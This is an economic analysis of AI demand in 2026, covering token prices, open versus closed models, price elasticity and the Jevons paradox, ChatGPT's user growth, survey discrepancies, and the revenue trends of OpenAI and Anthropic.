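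The figures up to July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August shares come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the August price change comes from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). The last row comes from heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026), which was published in October, so the row should refer to September.

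In August, the remaining 44 per cent of tokens took 86 per cent of the money, so on average each cost about eight times as much as an open-weight token. In July, Anthropic alone collected 65 per cent of spending on 30 per cent of tokens. The split was sharper still in programming, where the Chinese developer DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens and Anthropic took more than four fifths of the money. (Vercel values tokens at list prices, so these figures leave out any private discounts.)

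Buyers also paid for better models within the open-weight group. The group's share of spending more than doubled in July because of two new models built for long agent tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. Each cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

The average price fell in July entirely because customers used a cheaper mix of models. If they had kept June's mix, the average would hardly have changed. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30 per cent, while another quarter paid at least 20 per cent more per token than in June. Many of the teams that traded up had been using very cheap models. This fits Azhar's view that cheap AI leads people to better AI, but it would also happen if teams were trying out different models.

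### What the price gap shows

Closed models cost more than open-weight ones even when they score the same on tests. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models were 87 to 90 per cent cheaper at a given level of ability. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, puts the median closed model at 5.6 times the price of an open-weight one, without adjusting for ability. It finds no measurable change in the gap since 2023.

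Closed models still processed about three quarters of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, despite costing seven to ten times as much as open models with the same test scores. This suggests that the tests miss some of what buyers care about. Closed models may be better at real work than their scores indicate. Buyers may also be paying for customer support, privacy or a familiar name, so some of what looks like spending on better AI may be spending on these instead.

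### New models and old customers

Developers adopt new models quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025 and found that use of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks. In July 2026, 81 per cent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models added in the previous six months. In September, a model called Jev was used by more than twice the share of teams in its first 24 hours as any other recent release, according to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*.

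Some teams keep using older models, however. According to Vercel's *AI model leaderboards*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model that Google released in 2025, was still the main model of 3.7 per cent of teams between August and November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models on sale, had almost the same share (3.8 per cent). The teams still using Gemini 2.5 Flash may find it good enough, or they may not have got round to switching.

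Quick adoption doesn't always mean that buyers will pay more. Fradkin found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 4 Sonnet then displaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and developers who switched got a better model at almost exactly the same price.

A new model adds to total demand if it attracts new use rather than taking it from rivals. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, Fradkin saw no matching fall in the use of any competitor and concluded that it had expanded the market. Demirer and colleagues found the same for Grok Code Fast 1, which reached a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week. The Azure records show a different pattern for OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, when the share of firms using the other popular models fell steeply.

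The cases of market expansion are weaker than they look, because OpenRouter was growing so fast. Its daily tokens rose from about 50 billion to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025. If a rival would have grown from 10 billion tokens a day to 15 billion without the new model, but reached only 12 billion, it lost 3 billion a day to that model even though its usage rose. Grok Code Fast 1 was also free in a popular programming app, so its success is weak evidence of what buyers would pay for.

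Vercel's account of Kimi K3 has a similar weakness. It describes demand for the model as "new rather than diverted", because Moonshot's older models lost little use. But the requests could have come from other companies' models. Google's token volume fell by about 30 per cent that month, even though the total grew by 59 per cent, but most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek.

The clearest sign of demand for the most capable models comes from Claude Fable 5, an expensive model that Anthropic had to withdraw for three weeks because of export controls. When it returned on 1 July 2026, its daily use went back almost exactly to the previous level, and it accounted for 13.2 per cent of all spending on the gateway that month. Nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before, so the demand did not necessarily come from the same customers.

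### What a thousandfold price cut would do

Even if buyers choose cheaper models, they may use so many more tokens that they spend more in total. Whether they do depends on the price elasticity. If it has a constant value e, the quantity bought is

Q = A × p^(−e)

where p is the price and A is a constant that sets how much people buy at a given price. Spending is price times quantity:

p × Q = A × p^(1−e)

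A price cut reduces spending when e is below one and raises it when e is above one. The difference is small for a small price cut, but AI prices have fallen a great deal. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* based on the earlier study, estimates that the price of a given level of ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

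| Elasticity | Tokens after a thousandfold price cut | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 251 times as many | a quarter of the old level |
| 1.0 | 1,000 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times as many | twice the old level |
| 1.5 | about 32,000 times as many | 32 times the old level |

People use far more AI than before in all four cases, but in the first case, the companies that sell it lose three quarters of their revenue.

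People often call this the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Applied to AI, the paradox can mean that cheaper tokens raise total spending or that they raise the total use of computing and electricity. Spending and electricity use can move in opposite directions. Suppose the price of a token halves and people use 40 per cent more tokens, so spending falls by 30 per cent. If the price halved because each token takes half as much electricity, electricity use also falls by 30 per cent. If it halved because sellers accepted a lower profit, electricity use rises by 40 per cent.

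Demirer and colleagues assume that the price equals the cost of production, and define the paradox as a rise in spending. The rest of this section uses the same definition.

### Estimating the elasticity

Comparing cheap and expensive models gives a misleading estimate of price elasticity, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by using open-weight models, which several companies often host at different prices. Since each host offers the same model, differences in model quality can't explain why one host gets more business than another.

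They had 32,539 observations, each recording one day's tokens for one model at one host. The elasticity was 0.55 when they controlled only for the date and the host's speed, delay and maximum text length. It rose to 1.08 when they also controlled for differences between models. It was 1.11 when they compared hosts of the same model on the same day and controlled for lasting differences between hosts.

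They prefer this last figure, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. If prices fell a thousandfold, spending would fall by nearly 90 per cent at the lower end of that interval and rise about fortyfold at the upper end.

The estimate also counts switching between hosts, which makes it the wrong measure for predicting total spending, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two hosts each process 100 billion tokens a day, and one cuts its price by 10 per cent. It attracts 2 billion tokens of new use and takes 10 billion from the other host. Its tokens rise by 12 per cent, so its own elasticity appears to be 1.2. But if both hosts cut their prices by 10 per cent, nobody has a reason to switch. Each gains only the 2 billion new tokens, so the market's elasticity is 0.2.

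OpenRouter's software also chooses a host, partly by price, when the developer doesn't, so some of the measured response to price doesn't come from buyers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller than their estimate, and that price cuts probably don't raise total spending in the short run.

If hosts raise prices when they are busy, high prices will coincide with heavy use, which would instead make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues couldn't completely rule this out.

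*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis by Lisk (2026), grouped models by company and tier, such as Google's cheap models or Anthropic's best ones, and estimated an average elasticity of 0.78. For this estimate, Lisk had to assume the size of the total market, including use outside OpenRouter, and set it at twice OpenRouter's use. When he assumed 1.5 times instead, the elasticity rose to 1.10. So whether the estimate is above or below one depends on an assumption about people who aren't in the data.

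Lisk also found, more robustly, that buyers rarely moved between open-weight and closed models when prices changed. If one closed product became 10 per cent more expensive, use of another closed product rose by about 1.3 per cent, and use of an open-weight one by less than 0.1 per cent. But his data end in February 2026, before DeepSeek took so much of Google's share on Vercel's gateway.

### The discounts of summer 2026

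OpenAI provided a large price experiment in July 2026, soon after it released GPT-5.6 in three versions. Sol is the most capable, Terra is mid-range and Luna is the cheapest. From 27 July, developers could get Terra and Luna at half price through OpenRouter. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its list prices, by 20 per cent for Terra and 80 per cent for Luna. Luna then cost $0.20 per million input tokens, while Sol stayed at $5, according to LLM Gateway. OpenAI attributed the cuts to running its models more efficiently, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that it was also under pressure from cheap Chinese models.

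The first two rows of the table are from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, and the others follow from them.

| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Total price cut from 30 July | 60% | 90% |
| Daily tokens compared with before | 5.6 times | 13.8 times |
| Spending compared with before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Implied elasticity | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Use of Sol, which had no discount at first, rose by only 11 per cent. When it got its own half-price offer on 17 August, its use jumped too. Price clearly mattered, and OpenRouter's customers spent more on both discounted models than before. (The calculation ignores the first three days, when the discount was only 50 per cent.)

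But most of this could be switching. Terra and Luna's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points, and about three quarters of that came from other companies' models. Shares can't show how much of the use was new, because they always add up to 100%, so one model's gain is another's loss even if all of its use is new. OpenRouter reports that use of most rival models also rose gently in absolute terms. How much use Terra and Luna took from those models depends on how fast they would have grown otherwise, which nobody knows.

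Some of the new tokens may also have been usage that moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere. A developer who normally bought from OpenAI directly had to move her requests to OpenRouter to get the extra 50 per cent off. Other developers may have run large jobs early because they knew the offer would end. Camcorder buyers did the reverse when they delayed buying until a temporary price rise had passed.

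If that were the main reason, use should have dropped when the offer ended on 14 August. Instead, Terra and Luna's daily tokens were 38 per cent higher over the next six days than during the offer, although only about a third of the customers who had tried them were still using them. OpenAI's lower list prices stayed in place, so this doesn't show what would happen if they returned to their old level. Six days is also a short time, and both models were only a month old, so they might have been gaining users anyway.

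### Why the response may grow with time

Demirer and colleagues think the elasticity could be higher over several years than over a few days. When tokens get cheaper, a firm needs time to find a new task for them, build or buy software for it, and change how its employees work.

Much of that software doesn't exist yet. The 2026 article, as quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, describes the applications that turn models into usable products as still "in their infancy" in most industries. Factory owners likewise needed time to rearrange their machines before they could make full use of electric motors.

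Budgets also delay the response. A firm that always spends all of a fixed annual AI budget buys twice as many tokens when the price halves, so its elasticity is exactly one. It can spend more only when it sets the next budget. Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, an increase of about half. The price of a given level of ability was falling at the time. The firms may have been responding to lower prices, better models, or both.

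The elasticity could fall instead, because tokens are only part of the cost of using AI. Suppose a task takes $1 worth of tokens and $10 worth of an employee's time to check the result. A 90 per cent cut in the price of tokens lowers the total from $11 to $10.10, about 8 per cent. The next 90 per cent cut lowers it by less than 1 per cent. Unless checking gets cheaper too, buyers will respond less to each further cut, and an elasticity estimated from today's prices won't hold if token prices fall a thousandfold.

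### Better models change demand too

More reliable models reduce the work of checking their output and make new tasks possible. In the formula for spending, both effects raise A, the constant that sets how much people buy at a given price. If the elasticity is 0.8 and the price falls by 90 per cent, spending falls by 37 per cent if nothing else changes. But if better models also double the amount people want at any given price, spending rises by 26 per cent.

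This is why the thousandfold calculation can't predict what the industry will earn. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, but many buyers didn't stay at that level. In 2025, the average price that developers paid on OpenRouter stayed at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Use grew several times over with no lasting fall in that average, partly because each token could do more and partly because OpenRouter gained customers.

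The 2026 article, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, compares this with personal computers and smartphones, which became far more capable while their prices fell only modestly. Buyers of those products also got much of the benefit through better machines rather than lower prices.

For the 200-step software task, no number of cheap tokens from a weak AI can substitute for a strong one. So we can't simply say that people buy ability and that its price has collapsed, because that would treat a large amount of weak AI as a substitute for a small amount of strong AI.

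Changes in models' abilities and in the mix of models used also make it risky to estimate elasticity from monthly totals. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that customers of its gateway paid almost 20 per cent more per token in May 2026 than in April and still bought 20 per cent more tokens. In July, the average price fell by 13.6 per cent and they bought 59 per cent more. If price were the only cause, the elasticity would be about −1 in May and more than 3 in July. But July's average price fell partly because customers added huge numbers of cheap tokens.

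## Has the use of AI begun to level off?

More people used AI in 2026 than in 2025, and people who keep using it seem to use it more over time. It is less clear whether spending is still growing. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September 2026 and about the same at the end of November. Anthropic's was rising in October, so the pause may be limited to OpenAI.

### ChatGPT's users

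OpenAI counts someone as a weekly user of ChatGPT if she has sent it a message in the past seven days.

| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 400 million | – |
| October 2025 | 800 million | more than 50 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | about 20 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | about 20 million |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | more than 100 million |
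| Early December 2026 | more than 1.2 billion | – |

(OpenAI announced the 2025 figures at the time. Those for February and December 2026 come from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, and those for August and September from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.)

ChatGPT's growth had slowed well before it reached a billion weekly users. OpenAI had aimed to reach that number by the end of 2025. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reports that ChatGPT was still just short of it on 30 July 2026, seven months after the target date.

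By then, ChatGPT's user growth looked like the second half of an S-curve. If monthly gains had peaked when ChatGPT had about 600 million users, a logistic curve would level off at about 1.2 billion. On that curve, ChatGPT would have taken about eight months to grow from 1 billion to 1.15 billion users. Instead, it reached 1.2 billion in less than two months.

Some of that jump may come from a change in what OpenAI counts. It described the September figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include people who use its other products. The start of the school year may also have brought students back.

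The announced number has hardly changed since. But OpenAI tends to announce round numbers, so it could have added tens of millions of users in October and November without saying so.

About 6 billion people use the internet, including about 1.1 billion in China, where ChatGPT doesn't operate. Roughly a quarter of internet users outside China use ChatGPT each week. That share could still grow a lot, but nobody knows how many of the others will ever want it, and the ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate from early data.

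### Who is joining

People who usually adopt late are now adopting. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), every age group sent more messages in the first quarter, and people over 35 gained share. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that over the year to the second quarter, their share rose in nearly every country, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. (Both figures cover only users who gave their age.)

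OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that weekly ChatGPT users have increased on every continent since July 2023, with the fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia. Relative growth tends to be higher in places that started with few users. A country that goes from 1 million users to 10 million has grown tenfold but added far fewer people than one that goes from 100 million to 200 million.

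OpenAI also ranks countries by messages per person. Japan, for example, rose from 43rd to 35th in the first quarter. A country can climb this ranking because its own use is growing quickly or because use in the countries above it has stalled, so the rankings can't show whether the early adopters are close to their ceiling. However, OpenAI says adoption is still rising in North America and Europe.

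Use of AI still differed greatly between countries in 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared each country's share of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of conversations was about 4.6 times its share of population, and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. The average working-age Singaporean therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as the average working-age Nigerian. This measure combines adoption with depth of use, like the one in Comin and Mestieri's studies of earlier technologies.

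### Why surveys disagree

Company figures count accounts, and one person can have several. Surveys count people or firms, but their results range from under 10 per cent to over 50. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly ask Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Gallup asks employees about AI at work, and the US Census Bureau asks firms. The table shows their results for the summer of 2025.

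| Survey | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, all adults under 65 | Any use of generative AI | about 55% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, workers | Any use of generative AI for work | about 37% |
| Gallup, employees | Use at work at least a few times a year | 40% |
| Census Bureau, firms | Use in producing goods or services in the past two weeks | about 9% |

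The large gap between the shares of workers and firms using AI is partly arithmetic. Suppose a town has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 200 each. All of the large firms and none of the small ones use AI, and half of the workers in the large firms use it. A survey would find that 10 per cent of the town's firms and 41 per cent of its workers use AI.

Gallup and the Census Bureau also ask different questions. Gallup counts an employee as a user even if she only asks a chatbot to reword an email twice a year. Her employer may not know about it, and may not think of it as producing goods or services, which is what the Census Bureau used to ask firms about. In late 2025, the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share of firms that said yes nearly doubled. The jump between the old and new figures is mostly due to the change in wording.

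Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. The share of adults using generative AI rose by about 10 percentage points in the year to August 2025, and the share of workers using it for work rose by about 4. Gallup's figure doubled in two years, and the Census Bureau's more than doubled. By all these measures, adoption was still rising in the summer of 2025, though more slowly at work than elsewhere. These figures can't show whether adoption slowed in 2026.

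### Do people use it more over time?

OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task.

The figures come from a random 0.1 per cent of accounts opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity up to 31 May. OpenAI compared the messages each user sent in the latest 28 days with those from their first 28 days. It excluded anyone who was under 18, had been banned, or sent nothing in their first 28 days. Only accounts opened by about the end of November were old enough to contribute to the six-month figure, so it covers about six weeks of new users and leaves out the hundreds of millions who joined earlier.

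People who leave could distort the average. Suppose ten people sign up and each sends four messages a day. Six months later, five have stopped and the other five send six a day. Use among those who remain has risen by 50 per cent, but the group's total has fallen from 40 messages a day to 30. OpenAI says it excludes people who never got started, but doesn't say how it treats those who stop later.

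ChatGPT also changed during those months. OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8 per cent of the total. Long-standing users may therefore have increased their use because the product improved, rather than because they had gained experience with it.

The figure for kinds of task is weaker evidence because it is cumulative. OpenAI sorts messages into 53 categories and counts every category a user has ever tried, so the number can't fall. Someone who tries four kinds of task in her first month and four more over the next five months has doubled her total, but she is trying new things more slowly. She may also now be using ChatGPT for only one of the eight.

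These data leave out the heaviest users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, its tool for programmers, which OpenAI says probably makes the data under-represent business and technical use. Message counts are also a poor measure of this kind of work, because a single message can set an agent working for hours.

Tokens are a better but imperfect measure of that work. Google said it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month in the spring of 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion by October, nearly three times as many, but some of those tokens were in AI summaries that Google added to search results without being asked. On Vercel's gateway, where developers choose and pay for their models, token use grew by 59 per cent in July 2026 alone, but much of that growth was in very cheap models.

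### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualized revenue is the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a full year. OpenAI calculates its figure by adding income from current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its other services, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

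Over a longer period, the growth is still fast. OpenAI put its annualized revenue at a little over $20 billion for the end of 2025, so that figure grew about 2.5-fold in eleven months. The Next Web reported in November that actual revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, almost triple the amount a year earlier.

Two months are enough to show that growth slowed abruptly. Landymore reports growth of 50 per cent between the second and third quarters. At that pace, annualized revenue would have risen by about 31 per cent in two months, to $65 billion. OpenAI evidently expected a little less than that, since $50 billion was about 20 per cent below its target. Rounding can't explain a shortfall of $12 billion or more.

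But two months can't show whether growth has ended. Camera shipments fell in the recession of 2009 and set a record the next year.

The reported cause also doesn't fit a mature market very well. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. One early tester said he hated parts of it and did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming. Customers who leave for a rival's better model still care about quality. If AI were already good enough for most buyers, a disappointing new model should have mattered less, because they could have kept using the old one.

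Some customers may be satisfied with what they have. Landymore reports that revenue stopped growing because customers hadn't increased their spending. They may have taken their new work to a competitor, or had no new work for AI to do.

The number of paying users grew to more than 100 million in December, according to DoNews, from more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million business users in February. The share of weekly users who pay rose from between 6 and 7 per cent to about 8 per cent. If many of the new paying users joined in the autumn, they may have chosen cheap plans, or business customers may have cut back. Because subscribers pay a flat fee, heavier use does not necessarily raise revenue.

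### Sales through partners

In September, several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion instead of $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that the higher figure counted sales through cloud companies the way Anthropic does. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

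The difference can also affect reported growth. Suppose a firm that pays OpenAI $100 a month starts buying the same service through a cloud company, which passes $70 on to OpenAI. The firm spends as much as before, but OpenAI's reported revenue from the firm falls by 30 per cent. If OpenAI's customers moved towards partners in the autumn, their spending could have grown somewhat even though OpenAI's revenue was flat.

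### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it had to publish detailed accounts.

| Quarter | Revenue | Increase on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.9 billion (144%) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion (47%) |

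All the figures except the one for the first quarter of 2026 come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The first-quarter figure is the half-year total of $16.3 billion from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, minus Nolan’s second-quarter figure.

Revenue was about twelve times as high as a year earlier, but growth slowed in both dollar and percentage terms. Slower percentage growth alone would mean little, because a company this size can't keep more than doubling its revenue every quarter. But we would also expect smaller dollar increases if revenue had passed the steepest part of an S-curve.

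It would also happen if Anthropic cut its prices or ran short of computing power, and there is evidence of both. The company says price reductions and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent with the same amount of use, though some of that use may exist only because of the lower prices. Anthropic has also at times wanted more computing capacity than cloud companies would supply, and in the third quarter it was buying expensive capacity on short contracts, which companies don't usually do when they have too few customers.

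Anthropic's revenue kept growing in October. The company put its annualized revenue at about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about 19 per cent above the third-quarter average, which works out at $68 billion a year. The middle of October is two months after the middle of the third quarter, so revenue grew by about 9 per cent a month, or 30 per cent a quarter. A full quarter at that rate would increase revenue by roughly the same dollar amount as in the third quarter.

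Annualized figures can exaggerate revenue, however. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, according to a Reuters column quoted by Willison (2026). In May, Axios reported an anonymous consultant's claim that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it set no limits on employees' use (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the claim is true and the spending fell within the 28 days Anthropic counted, one customer's mistake added about $6.5 billion to annualized revenue, which had been about $30 billion in April.

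### One company or the whole market?

OpenAI's revenue was flat in October while Anthropic's grew, so combined spending on the two companies probably rose that month. Adding their totals would be misleading because they count partner sales differently. For the same reason, comparing Anthropic's $81 billion with OpenAI's $50 billion overstates Anthropic's lead. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's figure was about $70 billion in September.

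Google, the third large seller, doesn't publish a comparable figure. Its income from AI is spread across cloud computing, subscriptions that combine its Gemini assistant with online storage, and search advertising. Its cloud revenue was about $17.7 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, 48 per cent more than a year earlier, but that includes ordinary computing and storage.

Rivals' user numbers are also growing faster than ChatGPT's. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated in June 2026 that ChatGPT's app had a billion monthly users, 62 per cent more than a year earlier. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* reports that Claude's users increased by 640 per cent over the same period and Meta AI's by 973 per cent. But both started small, and ChatGPT's 62 per cent increase amounts to about 380 million people. Similarweb, another research firm, estimates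 that Claude's mobile app gained about 148 million users in the year to August, reaching 157 million.

Users can also switch quickly. On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, about four times as many people uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app. Switching like this reduces demand for one product but not for AI overall. Many people also use several assistants, so adding up the companies' users would count them more than once.

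### Could chatbots go the way of compact cameras?

Compact cameras lost most of their buyers once phones had good enough cameras. AI assistants are now built into many products people already use, such as search engines, messaging apps and office software, so standalone chatbots might lose most of their users too.

The best evidence for this is how quickly such assistants reach people. By the companies' own counts, Meta AI had a billion monthly users 20 months after launch, Gemini after about 41 months, and ChatGPT after 44. Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram, and Google put Gemini into Android phones. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would also power a new version of Siri, the iPhone's assistant.

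Google's and Meta's user counts probably overstate how many people chose their assistants. Someone who taps the Meta AI button in WhatsApp by accident may count as a user without having switched from ChatGPT. Google claimed 900 million monthly users for Gemini in May 2026, but Sensor Tower, which uses the same method for every app, estimated 662 million. Meta hasn't given a total for Meta AI since May 2025.

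Making an AI tool available doesn't guarantee that people will pay for it. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that businesses were paying for 15 million seats of Copilot, the assistant in its office software. It had more than 450 million business seats for the software itself, so only about 3 per cent included the paid assistant.

Claude's growth is the strongest evidence that a separate chatbot can do well. Anthropic has no phone, search engine or social network to promote it on, and people had to choose it over assistants they already had. ChatGPT also gained hundreds of millions of users while Google and Meta were giving their assistants away. But growth alone is weak evidence that this will last, because camera sales kept growing for most of the seven years after Nisselson predicted that phones would replace compact cameras.

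The convenience of a built-in alternative is also less of a threat to chatbots than it was to compact cameras. Owners of compact cameras had to carry a second device, whereas ChatGPT is an app on the phone that people already carry, so a built-in assistant saves them only a tap or two. Its greater advantage may be access, because the phone's maker can let it read messages, check the calendar and operate other apps without asking for permission each time. That access matters much more for booking a trip than for finding a recipe.

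If people moved to built-in assistants, the companies behind today's chatbots could still supply the models. Sony lost most of its compact camera sales but became the largest maker of image sensors for phones. Copilot already runs partly on OpenAI's models. With such a shift, OpenAI would have fewer users of its own, and its revenue would depend on what Microsoft and others were willing to pay for its models.

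### Or could chatbots absorb other software?

Chatbots might turn out to be more like smartphones than digital cameras. Smartphones took over the functions of many other devices, and chatbots are taking on tasks that people used to do with separate programs.

Search is the clearest case. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Adam Fry of OpenAI said in early November that ChatGPT receives about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. OpenAI hasn't explained the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Google said in 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. A fifth of that is a trillion, or about 16 a week for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, which seems high unless "search-like" covers many ordinary questions. People may also never have typed some of these questions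 into Google, so we can't infer that Google lost them.

Appel and colleagues found that people began using Claude for new tasks as a result of new features. Tasks that involve searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03 to 0.49 per cent of conversations between early 2025 and August 2025, after Anthropic added web search. Conversations about writing new code rose from 4.1 to 8.6 per cent, and some users may have been making a small program instead of buying one.

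If AI assistants take over the work of other software, spending on AI could rise even without new users. But people could also use AI more without paying more for it. Most people pay nothing to search the web, so an assistant that replaces search engines may have to make money from advertising, as Google does. OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising business is "scaling rapidly", but gave no figure.

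### Consumers, firms and agents

Consumers are probably furthest along in adopting AI, at least in rich countries. More than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI by 2025, and older people now account for a growing share of ChatGPT's messages. If nearly every American eventually uses AI, the number of new users each year in the United States is already close to its peak, though it may keep rising for years elsewhere. Few consumers pay for AI, so their spending could keep growing after adoption levels off, or fall if free assistants become good enough.

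Firms seem to be at an earlier stage. In Gallup's 2025 survey, only about 8 per cent of American employees used AI at work every day. Just over 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of those spent at least $10 million. By comparison, the United States alone has roughly 20,000 firms with 500 or more employees. But firms can cut back quickly. Usage charges made up 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many customers had made no long-term commitment, so a fall in use would reduce revenue within weeks.

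The use of agents shows no sign of levelling off yet, although the data are thin. The share of Claude conversations in which the user handed over a whole task rose from 27 to 39 per cent over about eight months in 2025. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, 77 per cent of use was delegated in this way. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. This is a measure of supply, but the shortage of computing power suggests that customers were using most of it. Anthropic plans for millions of agents working at once on assignments that last for weeks, and it warns investors that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with them.
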